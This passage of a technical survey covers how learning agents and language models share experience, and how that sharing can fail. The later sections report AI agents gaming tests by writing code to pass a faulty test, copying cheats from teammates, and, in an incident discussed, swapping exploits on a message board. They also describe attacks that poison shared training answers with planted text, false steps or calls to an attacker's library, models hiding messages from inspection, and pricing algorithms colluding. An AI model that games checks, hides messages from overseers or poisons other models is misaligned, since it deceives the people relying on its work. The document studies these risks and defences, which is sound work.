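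In Peer Rollout Pooling (PRP), a learner combines the answers of all M models into one group and trains on all of them:

PRP loss = − (1/MK) Σ meanₜ min( wₜ A, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The sum runs over all the answers in the pool, and A is an answer's reward compared with the pool's average. For another model's answer, wₜ is the learner's probability of the token divided by that of the model that wrote the answer. "Naive pooling" omits this correction and divides by the learner's own recent probability instead, which treats received answers much as SAPO does.

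In Cross-Policy GRPO Advantage Sharing (XGRPO), models exchange only rewards. The learner trains on its own K answers with the usual GRPO loss, but calculates their advantages from the pool's average and standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄ₚₒₒₗ) / (σₚₒₒₗ + a small constant)

Liu and colleagues analyse this version mathematically, but their description of the experiments differs from it. In the experiments, a program averages the models' advantages for each problem and mixes the result into each model's own advantages with a weight of 0.2. As described, this average would always be zero, because each model's advantages for a problem add up to zero. The actual program presumably did something else, so the theory and the experiments may cover slightly different methods.

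In Success-Gated Transfer (SGT), a learner receives another model's answer only if all its own attempts failed and the other model has a correct one:

SGT loss = GRPO loss − λ g log π(y\* | x)

Here g is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, y\* is one correct answer from the other models' successful attempts, and π(y\* | x) is the learner's probability of writing y\* in response to problem x. In the experiments, the log-probability was averaged over the answer's tokens and λ was 0.1. The added term is ordinary imitation, without an importance ratio.

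PRP needs the sender's probability for each of the receiver's tokens, which is awkward when the two models split words differently. The sender might split "algorithm" into "al", "go" and "rithm", and the receiver into "alg" and "orithm". Liu and colleagues add up the sender's log-probabilities for the whole word and divide the sum evenly among the receiver's tokens. If the sender's three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, the receiver's two tokens get −0.3 each.

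This preserves the probability of each word but not of each token. The rule fails for Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, so Liu and colleagues apply it to single characters in these scripts. Even with the alignment, at least one token had a ratio above 10 in 10% of the answers passed between two Qwen models and in 20% of those passed between a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

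### One problem, four attempts each

Suppose models A and B each make four attempts at a problem. All of A's attempts fail and two of B's succeed, so the average reward across the eight attempts is 0.25. The table shows what A trains on under each method. To keep the numbers simple, advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Method | A's four wrong answers | B's two right answers | B's two wrong answers |
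|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | Advantage 0 | Not used | Not used |
| PRP | Advantage −0.25 each | Advantage 0.75 each, with importance ratios | Advantage −0.25 each, with importance ratios |
| XGRPO | Advantage −0.25 each | Only the rewards used | Only the rewards used |
| SGT | Advantage 0 | One answer imitated with weight 0.1 | Not used |

PRP gives A the most information, but the importance ratio weakens the updates that A most needs. Suppose B's solution depends on a step whose first token has a probability of 0.5 under B but only 0.01 under A. The ratio is 0.02, so the update towards that token has a weight of 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015. SEAC has the same problem when a receiver gives a very low probability to the action that led to a partner's success.

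With XGRPO, A's four answers score below the pool's average, so training makes all of them less likely. The update contains no information about what the right answer is. Liu and colleagues prove that two pools with the same rewards but different correct texts produce the same update.

With SGT, A imitates one of B's right answers. The unlikely token gets as much weight as any other, so the crucial step isn't discounted. If A gives the answer an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, the added loss is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Liu and colleagues measured averages between −0.23 and −0.80 for such answers, or typical token probabilities of 79% down to 45%. The failing model could therefore have written most of the text itself, and success may depend on a few unusual tokens.

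SGT has no effect on B, which already has two right answers, and it stops helping A once A can solve the problem. If the models solve a problem with probabilities p_A and p_B, the chance that A receives an answer is

(1 − p_A)ᴷ × [1 − (1 − p_B)ᴷ]

If each model makes four attempts and B's success rate is 50%, the chance that A fails every attempt while B succeeds at least once is 76% when A's success rate is 5%, and 6% when it is 50%. SAPO, by contrast, keeps training each model on received answers at the same rate even as the model improves. SGT depends on the checker, though, and a flaw in the checker could allow answers that exploit it to spread.

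### How pooling can mislead a learner

Liu and colleagues also analyse the risk of training on other models' answers. Let ρ(y) be the learner's probability of a whole answer divided by the sender's. With exact ratios, the estimated gradient is right on average, but its variance can be as large as

A²ₘₐₓ G² (1 + χ²)

where Aₘₐₓ is the largest advantage, G bounds the gradient of an answer's log-probability, and 1 + χ² is the average of ρ² over the sender's answers. If both models are the same, this average is 1. In the earlier example of a receiver that goes left with probability 0.9 and a sender that does so with probability 0.1, it is 8.1, which is why 100 of the sender's records had an effective sample size of about 12.

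Ratios multiply over the tokens of an answer, as they do over the steps of a long sequence. If each token independently multiplied the average of ρ² by 1.01, a 500-token answer would multiply it by about 145.

Without the ratios, pooling can even push the learner in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues prove this with an example that has one right answer and two wrong ones. The table uses one set of values that their proof allows. A softmax turns the scores in the last two rows into the learner's probabilities.

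| | Right answer | Wrong answer X | Wrong answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Sender's probability | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Advantage | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Correct change in score | +0.22 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Change from the sender's answers, without ratios | +0.12 | +0.17 | −0.29 |

The sender nearly always gives answer Y, so the update strongly discourages an answer that the learner hardly ever gives. Most of the probability taken from Y goes to X, the learner's most common wrong answer. Because X's score rises more than the right answer's, the learner becomes slightly less likely to answer correctly. Weighting the sender's answers by importance ratios would correct the update's direction on average, but 1 + χ² is 12.6 here, so 100 of the sender's answers would be only about as useful as eight of the learner's own.

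The example proves that harm is possible but doesn't show how common it is. The push towards the wrong answer is also weak. Training on an equal number of the learner's own answers would push it towards the right answer more than 20 times as strongly.

The reversal also depends on comparing the sender's answers with the learner's success rate of 33%. In SAPO, the learner receives whole groups of answers, and each answer is compared with the average of its own group. The sender's average is 4%, so answer Y would have an advantage of only −0.04. The scores would change by +0.04, 0.00 and −0.04, which makes the right answer more likely. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a separate score for each answer, this comparison can never reverse the correct gradient, because right answers always have positive advantages and wrong ones negative. This is not guaranteed in a neural network, where changing one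 answer's probability also changes others. Still, comparing answers within their own group may be one reason SAPO worked without correcting for the sender.

### What the three levels achieved

Liu and colleagues' main experiment paired Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general one. Both trained for 15 passes through MATH, a collection of competition problems, with five attempts per problem. The table shows each treatment's gain, in percentage points, over the models' accuracy before training.

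| Treatment | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| GRPO alone, then imitation of the other model's right answers | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| GRPO with SGT | 17.9 | 25.3 |

SGT added 1.0 and 3.8 points to GRPO, while imitating the same kind of answers after training undid much of what the models had learned. Liu and colleagues conclude that the timing and the gate matter. But the later imitation also used a different learning rate and changed only a small set of added weights. The models also no longer practised on problems of their own. Removing only the gate from SGT would show how much it contributes.

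Pooling whole answers gave lower average accuracy than GRPO alone. It helped the stronger model during part of training but held back the weaker one. Without the importance correction, the mathematics model finished at 58% instead of 69%, and the general model fell from a peak of about 54% to 46%. PRP also made the stronger model's answers less varied, whereas SGT kept variety at or above the level of GRPO alone.

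XGRPO performed as well as or slightly better than GRPO alone for most of training. Replacing the shared rewards with random disturbances made learning worse, so the rewards seem to carry useful information. In three other groups of models, the curves for XGRPO and GRPO largely overlapped.

The benefit is probably small because, in theory, a shared average reduces the noise in training only if it estimates the ideal baseline better than the learner's own average does. The ideal baseline is roughly the learner's own success rate. If two models have success rates of 40% and 50% on a problem and make four attempts each, the average of all eight attempts estimates the first model's rate with a typical error of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for the average of its own four. If their success rates are 10% and 90%, the typical error is 0.41 for the shared average and 0.15 for the first model's own average.

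The methods also differ in how much extra computation they need. For a set of answers with 3.2 million tokens, XGRPO needed no extra processing and SGT processed 21,168 more tokens, or 0.65%. PRP had to process every token a second time to find its probability under the other model. These figures leave out training the second model, which may add the most computation for someone who wants only one.

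SGT adds so little because it rarely applies. In a sample of 256 problems, the mathematics model received an answer on nine and the general model on seven. Both models failed every attempt on another 61, so they had nothing to share. The general model could help with only nine of the 70 problems that the mathematics model never solved. SGT applied more often in a group of three Qwen models, on 9% of MATH problems and 31% of the questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

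Liu and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Establishing a 1-point gain would take about 16 runs per method, according to the formula in the discussion of sample sizes, even if the standard deviation between runs were only 1 point. The 3.8-point gain is more promising but also needs repeating. The curves are enough to show that uncorrected pooling did badly in this pair of models, but not to rank SGT, XGRPO and GRPO reliably.

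The largest reported gains came from a shorter experiment, in which a Llama and a Ministral model trained as a pair with SGT for 50 steps. On several question-answering tests, they scored 10 to 30 points higher than with GRPO alone. Some models scored very low before training because the checker accepted answers only in a particular format. A partner's correct answer also demonstrates that format, so part of the gain may have the same source as the rapid early progress in SAPO. Training models on a partner's correct answers to different problems would help measure this effect.

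The two studies seem to disagree about uncorrected answers, since SAPO's models gained from them and Liu and colleagues' models did not. The proportion of received data doesn't explain the difference, because it was one half in both SAPO's best setting and the pool of two Qwen models. SAPO's models began as copies of one another, though, so each was probably quite likely to produce the answers it received from the others. SAPO also filtered the groups and scored each answer against its own group. But its gain was in reward during training, and a test on new problems might have shown a smaller gain.

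### Sharing written notes instead of training data

Agents built on language models can also share experience without changing any weights. A program writes notes on finished tasks and later adds the relevant ones to another agent's prompt. The receiving agent doesn't train, so this isn't experience sharing in the strict sense, but designers still have to choose what to share and keep out anything that would mislead.

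*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns each success or failure into a note and removes the details of the task before sharing it. It ranks notes by how relevant they are and how well other agents did on tasks after receiving them, excluding the receiving agent's own results. It then combines the shared notes with the agent's own.

On GAIA, a test of research tasks that require several steps and tools, XferAgent raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna from 48.2% without notes to 52.2%. All five competing memory systems lowered it, to between 41.9% and 47.5%. Irrelevant or misleading notes can evidently be worse than none. In tests of XferAgent's separate parts, removing the ranking by past results lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, which cancelled the entire gain. Letting the system pick shared notes that weren't linked to one another lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, as did removing shared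 notes. Removing the agent's own notes lowered it by only 1.3 points, so shared notes mattered more in these tests, although the paper describes the agent's own notes as more important.

All of these differences could be partly chance. In a separate test on 45 tasks, Li and colleagues changed a setting that had no effect on which notes the agent received, and accuracy still fell by 11 points. Chance fluctuations shrink as the number of tasks grows, so the equivalent on the 301 tasks of the main test would be about 4 points, as large as XferAgent's whole advantage over no notes.

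A note in a prompt can also have too much influence. Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, compare it to training with a learning rate close to 1, since a single lucky outcome can determine what the agent does next. They recommend pooling agents' complete records and drawing conclusions from many of them at once. (They work for Kioxia, a storage manufacturer that would benefit if agents kept more data.)

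*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical filter to guard against lucky outcomes. Each agent keeps notes about its own surroundings and proposes general ones for a shared memory. The system counts the episodes that support and contradict each general note, and accepts the note only if a cautious estimate of its success rate, the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval, is at least 0.35. One success in one episode gives an estimate of 0.27, which is too low, while two in two gives 0.43, which is enough. Five successes in ten episodes also gives 0.27, so a note with a mixed record needs more support.

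In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, this filter reduced the shared memory from 736 notes to 426. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher in familiar homes and 1.4 points higher in new ones than with a filter that used the plain success rate. Choosing notes to suit the current step had a much larger effect. Agents that always received five of their own notes and five shared ones did 10.7 points worse in familiar homes and 16.1 points worse in new ones, although they had more notes to read. Shared notes were especially useful in new homes, where agents with only their own notes succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the full system. Liao and colleagues made these comparisons with one fixed set of notes, so the small gain from the statistical filter is much less certain than the large gain from choosing notes step by step.

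Another option is to consult other agents only when necessary. In *Multi-Agent Agentic Graph Learning via Structural Signatures* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2026), each agent classifies items in one region of a network, such as papers linked by citations, and keeps a private memory of its past cases. Before answering, it checks its success rate on cases with a similar structure. If the rate is too low, the system calculates the same rate for the other agents and brings the most successful ones into a debate. Like SGT, this system lets others influence an agent only when it is likely to fail alone, but it predicts failure from past results, whereas SGT waits until every attempt has failed.

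## Sharing between agents with different interests or doubtful honesty

Researchers normally build experience sharing into the training program, so an agent cannot withhold a record or send a false one. This changes when the agents belong to different owners. A robot from a competing firm may do better by keeping a discovery to itself, and a volunteer on an open network may send records designed to corrupt other people's models. Even if every record is true, faster learning can leave a group worse off when the agents are learning to exploit each other.

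### Does faster learning mean more cooperation?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a stag hunt, each agent chooses whether to hunt stag or hare. Both earn 4 if they hunt stag. An agent that hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and an agent that hunts stag alone earns 0. Each game lasts one step, so the TD error is the reward minus the old estimate.

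Suppose a group of agents uses TD error to choose which experiences to share, as in SUPER. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents have been cooperating, and they value cooperation at 3 and defection at 1. In the stag hunt, they have been hunting hare, which they value at 3. They value stag at 0 because every agent that hunted it did so alone.

| Game | Outcome for the agent | Reward | Old estimate | TD error |
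|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | It exploits a cooperator | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Its partner exploits it | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Stag hunt | It hunts hare | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | It hunts stag alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag | 4 | 0 | +4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the record of the first successful exploitation has the largest error, so it spreads through the group. After training on this record seven times with a learning rate of 0.1, a receiver values defection above 3 and starts to defect. The victim's record has the next largest error. If there is enough bandwidth for it to spread too, it lowers the estimates for cooperation. Ordinary cooperation has an error of 0, so agents don't send records of it.

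The shared record correctly shows which action gives a higher reward. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating when the other agent cooperates and 1 more when it defects, so accurate estimates would also rank defecting higher. Sharing only makes the agents start defecting sooner, and once both defect, each pair's total reward falls from 6 to 2.

In the stag hunt, the same rule can help the group. Agents share the first joint success but not the failures of those who hunt stag alone. After 14 updates on the success, a receiver values stag above 3 and starts to hunt it. This estimate may be too optimistic, because stag has a higher expected reward than hare only if the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time. If most of the group switches at about the same time, the estimate becomes accurate. If only a few agents switch, they hunt alone, and each failure now has an error of about −3. Agents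 then share the failures too, which can lead the group to go back to hunting hare.

Sharing by TD error therefore spreads surprising experiences, whether or not they are cooperative. SUPER did better than independent learners in a stag hunt, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not test it in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Nine hundred agents with one policy

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on the prisoner's dilemma. Its 900 agents occupied a 30-by-30 grid, where each agent played against its four neighbours at every step and earned the average of the four payoffs. Two cooperators each received 1, and two defectors each received 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector received 1 + D and the cooperator received −D, with D between 0.10 and 0.40. Each agent observed only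 its own last action and its neighbours' last actions.

All the agents used one Q-network and trained it on one replay buffer, so they shared parameters as well as data. The buffer held 90,000 transitions, which covered only the last 100 steps of the whole population.

A temperature parameter controlled how randomly the agents acted, and it fell over 95,000 training steps. The agents then played 5,000 steps without learning, during which Weng and Lee measured the share of cooperative actions. They ran every setting with 30 random seeds.

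Cooperation declined as either exploration or D increased. At D = 0.25, it was relatively high when the average temperature in the first half of training was at most 0.2, and fell steadily at higher temperatures. The same decline appeared with 2,500 agents and with different network sizes, buffer sizes and optimisers. Training remained stable, but the agents settled on policies with little cooperation, and their value estimates for cooperating and defecting became almost equal.

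Weng and Lee's explanation is that each agent's random moves disturb its neighbours, and a single network has to absorb all these disturbances at once. To test it, they split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. They report that this consistently eased the problem, which overstates their evidence. For each level of exploration, they found the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a threshold. This value fell steadily as exploration increased with one network, but with ten it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered.

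However, the threshold was 55% cooperation for the single network and only 15% for the groups, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Splitting the agents into groups improved the trend in cooperation but did not raise its level.

Adding the temperature and the stage of training to each observation worked better, much like the fingerprints Foerster and colleagues used for outdated records. With both additions, cooperation stayed roughly level as exploration increased. Either one alone helped only over part of the exploration range.

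The study did not include agents that kept separate networks but trained on pooled data, so it cannot show whether experience sharing alone would have the same effect.

Selfish learners can learn to cooperate if defecting has later consequences. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained separate Q-learners on a similar game. Agents paired at random learned to defect. When agents could choose partners after seeing everyone's last action, they first learned to pick cooperators and exploit them, then to retaliate against defectors. After about 15,000 episodes they mostly cooperated. With more exploration, the agents went through these stages faster but cooperated less in the end.

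### Why a self-interested agent would share

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which part-funded the work on SUPER, published the report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The report points out that information is a strategic asset, so a selfish agent has a reason to protect what others don't know.

Suppose two robots from rival firms compete for 100 requests a day, and the better one delivers 70 of them. If it shares its experience and the other robot catches up, each delivers 50. The better robot gains from sharing only if the improved service attracts more than 140 requests a day in total.

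Two robots that have each discovered something different have more reason to share their records. If each robot's records let the other make three extra deliveries a day, and sending them reduces the sender's own deliveries by one a day, both gain two a day when both share. Each would gain three by receiving without sending, so sharing is itself a prisoner's dilemma. If each robot stops sharing with a partner that withholds, withholding gains a robot three deliveries once and none afterwards, while sharing gains it two every day. Sharing is at least as good if 2 / (1 − γ) ≥ 3, which means a discount factor γ of at least one third.

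This arrangement works only if a robot can tell when its partner is withholding records. A sender could transmit hundreds of records of driving along the main aisle and none of the new route. The receiver can measure whether the records fill gaps in its coverage or have large TD errors under its own estimates, but it can't tell from either measure what the sender left out. Agents might withhold less if they could choose whom to share with based on how useful each partner's past records were. Anastassacos and colleagues' results make this idea plausible, although their agents chose partners for a game and exchanged no data.

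Even a willing sender may have trouble convincing the receiver. Hammond and colleagues compare this to selling a used car, where an honest seller wants to reveal the car's condition but the buyer has no reason to believe them. They discuss proposals in which an agent discloses information only if it is guaranteed not to end up worse off by doing so. Software agents might be able to give such guarantees more easily than people can, because others can inspect their code.

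### Rivals and customers

Sharing within a team can help its members while harming another team. In Adversarial-Pursuit, SUPER reduced the prey's losses by about 213 points per episode. Predators gain each point that the prey lose, so the predators' gains fell by the same amount.

A rival team that falls behind could start sharing too. The two advantages might then cancel, leaving both teams with only the communication overhead. The rival could also intercept the other team's records, which would show where the prey hide and which routes the team has learned. A competing team therefore has a reason to encrypt its records and send few of them.

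Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the group. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems "collusion". Their main example is the German petrol market. After stations adopted algorithms that adjusted prices automatically, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Exchanging records could make collusion easier to learn, though this is conjecture and not a finding about experience sharing. If two sellers' agents shared the records with the largest TD errors, they would share the record of the first day on which both charged a high price, because the profit would be surprisingly large. They would share the record of the first profitable undercutting for the same reason, so sharing might also break up a high-price arrangement.

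Inspecting the exchanged records may not reveal collusion, at least when the records are text. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time. More capable models did this better than weaker ones, and none had been trained to do it.

### Poisoned answers that earn full reward

In SAPO, each receiver calculates the rewards itself, so a sender gains nothing by lying about a score. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed that this check is not enough. (Two of them work at Gensyn, which developed SAPO.) Their attacker adds extra text to correct answers. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when the answer receives the full reward, training reinforces the extra text along with the solution.

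In the main tests, four participants, one of them malicious, trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues ran each test with five seeds and tried two defences. The first rejects answers containing tokens to which the receiver's own model assigns low probability. The second uses a separate judge model to check whether an answer is malicious.

| What the attacker adds | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge |
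|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Appears in almost all answers within about 40 rounds | Works | Works |
| The false step 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Fails | Works only after round 50 |
| A call to the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Works | Works |
| Unnecessary length | Answers more than double in length | Fails | Fails |

An attacker that writes a whole group of answers can strengthen the attack by including nonsense. Suppose that a fraction q of the group is correct but poisoned, and the rest earns nothing. After division by the standard deviation, each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − q) / q). Multiplying by q gives their combined weight in the group:

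q × √((1 − q) / q) = √(q(1 − q))

This is largest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and it is still 0.4 at q = 0.2. Blagoev and colleagues also conclude that poisoning half the group is most effective. At q = 1, all the advantages are 0, so the attack fails.

SAPO's models publish whole groups of answers, so they are vulnerable to this version of the attack. Comparing each answer with its own group's average helps protect a receiver from an honest sender with a very different policy, but it lets a dishonest sender choose the average.

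The token check requires every token to be among the 50 most likely at that point under the receiver's model. It takes little compute, but it is suitable only when all the participants have identical models. If the models differed, it would also reject the unlikely steps that can make another model's answer worth learning from. The check misses the false sum because "5" is a plausible enough continuation, and it misses the long answers because the attacker generates them with the same model.

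The judge, a model with 14 billion parameters that reasoned before deciding, accepted only 3.75% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of honest, high-quality answers. If a quarter of incoming answers contained the phrase, they would make up about 1.6% of those accepted. Without reasoning, the judge accepted 95% of honest answers and 86% of those with the phrase. A larger judge accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase even with reasoning. None of the attacks tried to deceive the judge, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

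Blagoev and colleagues advise against discarding answers with unusual rewards as a defence, because a rare high reward early in training is often what a model needs to learn from.

### Where a record came from

The strongest check would be for the receiver to repeat the sender's work. If all participants have identical models, publish their random seeds and run software that gives the same result on every machine, the receiver can regenerate each answer and reject any that doesn't match. Blagoev and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

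Agents can also label each record with its sender, its date and the version of the policy that produced it. This is a weaker measure that also works for different kinds of agents. A signed label proves who sent a record, but not that the record is true. With signed labels, the receiver can limit each sender's share of its buffer and delete all of a sender's records after finding a false one, though deleting them does not undo earlier training on them.

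Robots' records are harder to check than answers to mathematics problems. A receiver that has the reward rule can recalculate the reward, but it cannot confirm that the sender reached the dock.

Some methods designed for honest senders make false records more harmful. Suppose a sender falsely reports that driving into a wall earned a reward of 10. The receiver's own experience keeps its estimate near 0, so the record's TD error stays near 10. Prioritized replay with an exponent of 0.6 then draws that record about 16 times as often as one with an error of 0.1. Importance ratios are also vulnerable because they depend on a probability that the sender reports. If the sender took an action with probability 0.9 but reports 0.1, its record counts nine times as much, unless the receiver caps the ratio.

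### Averaging reports from several agents

When several agents report on the same situation, a receiver can compare their reports. Suppose ten robots estimate the value of a route. Eight honest robots report values between 7.4 and 8.6, averaging 8, and two dishonest ones report 100. The plain average is 26.4, but a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest reports is about 8.2.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, built a version of Q-learning around this idea. It repeats three steps:

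1. A server sends its table of Q-values to every agent.
2. Each agent collects transitions without changing the table. For every state and action it visits, it averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and sends the averages to the server.
3. The server takes a trimmed mean of the agents' reports for each entry and updates the table once.

Averaging before sending is important because single transitions vary so much that honest agents can look as different from each other as from a dishonest one. If N agents each collect T transitions and a fraction ε of them, less than one half, is dishonest, the error is roughly proportional to

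1/√(NT) + ε/√T

With 100 honest agents, the error is about a tenth of a lone agent's. If 20 of the 100 are dishonest, it rises to about 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of a lone agent's, and adding more agents in the same proportions cannot bring it below 0.2. These estimates leave out logarithmic factors and the effect of rarely visited states. Maity and Mitra proved that some error from dishonest agents is unavoidable, although it shrinks as each agent collects more data.

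Without a safeguard, sharing can be worse than working alone. In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2021), three faulty agents made two standard methods perform worse than a single agent, and one kind of fault stopped both from learning. A method that filtered out the faulty agents withstood all three kinds of fault tested.

These methods train one common policy or table, but an agent with its own policy could apply a trimmed mean to the reports it receives. However, Maity and Mitra's guarantee requires several sources for every state and action, most of them honest. A robot that has just found a new route is the only source on it, so averaging cannot show whether its report is true. The receiver may have to try the route itself, which takes one trip and produces a record it can trust.

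### Keeping records private

A robot's transitions can include video of people and workplaces. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) gives self-driving cars as an example of agents whose records may be too private and too large to send. Its agents collaborate without exchanging raw trajectories. They also don't rely on one trusted server to combine and filter their updates, because a fault in that server would affect every agent.

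Sending summaries reduces what others can learn about an agent but does not make the agent anonymous. In Maity and Mitra's basic method, an agent reports exactly 0 for any state-action pair it did not visit in the current round, so the server can often work out which states the agent visited.

Privacy also makes some defences harder to use. A judge model needs the full text of an answer, and a signed label identifies its sender. A trimmed mean needs only summaries, but without the raw records, a receiver can't investigate why one agent's report differs from the rest. The group then has to rely on most of its members being honest.

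### Cheating that spreads by observation

Bad behaviour can also spread when no agent intends to deceive the others or trains on shared data. Hammond and colleagues call the general problem a network effect, where small changes in some agents or their connections greatly change the whole group's behaviour. In one of their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Notes could deteriorate in this way if agents rewrite them before passing them on, but copying a transition does not change it.

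Reward hacking is one kind of bad behaviour, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how it spreads between agents, using 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

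In many of the experiments, the agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. The results below all come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
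| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The agents picked up the habit from what they read, since their models' weights were fixed throughout. The effect also carried over to a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

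Vaid also built networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, with one cheater planted in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record had marked a cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

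Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The rates may not apply to other work, because all the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw.

It is uncertain how strongly such cheating spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents exchanged exploits through a message board, and suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's main comparisons avoid this selection problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that agents can also pick up cheating from the code and memory of an agent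 that learned it through reinforcement learning.

Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a training set would have lasting effects. Blagoev and colleagues' tests with poisoned answers show that training on shared attempts can pass on unwanted behaviour. Success-Gated Transfer (SGT) would be especially exposed to cheats that exploit a faulty test, because all of an honest model's attempts fail such a test and SGT would then have that model imitate any cheat by another model that passed. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and the same rule could determine which attempts enter a shared training set.
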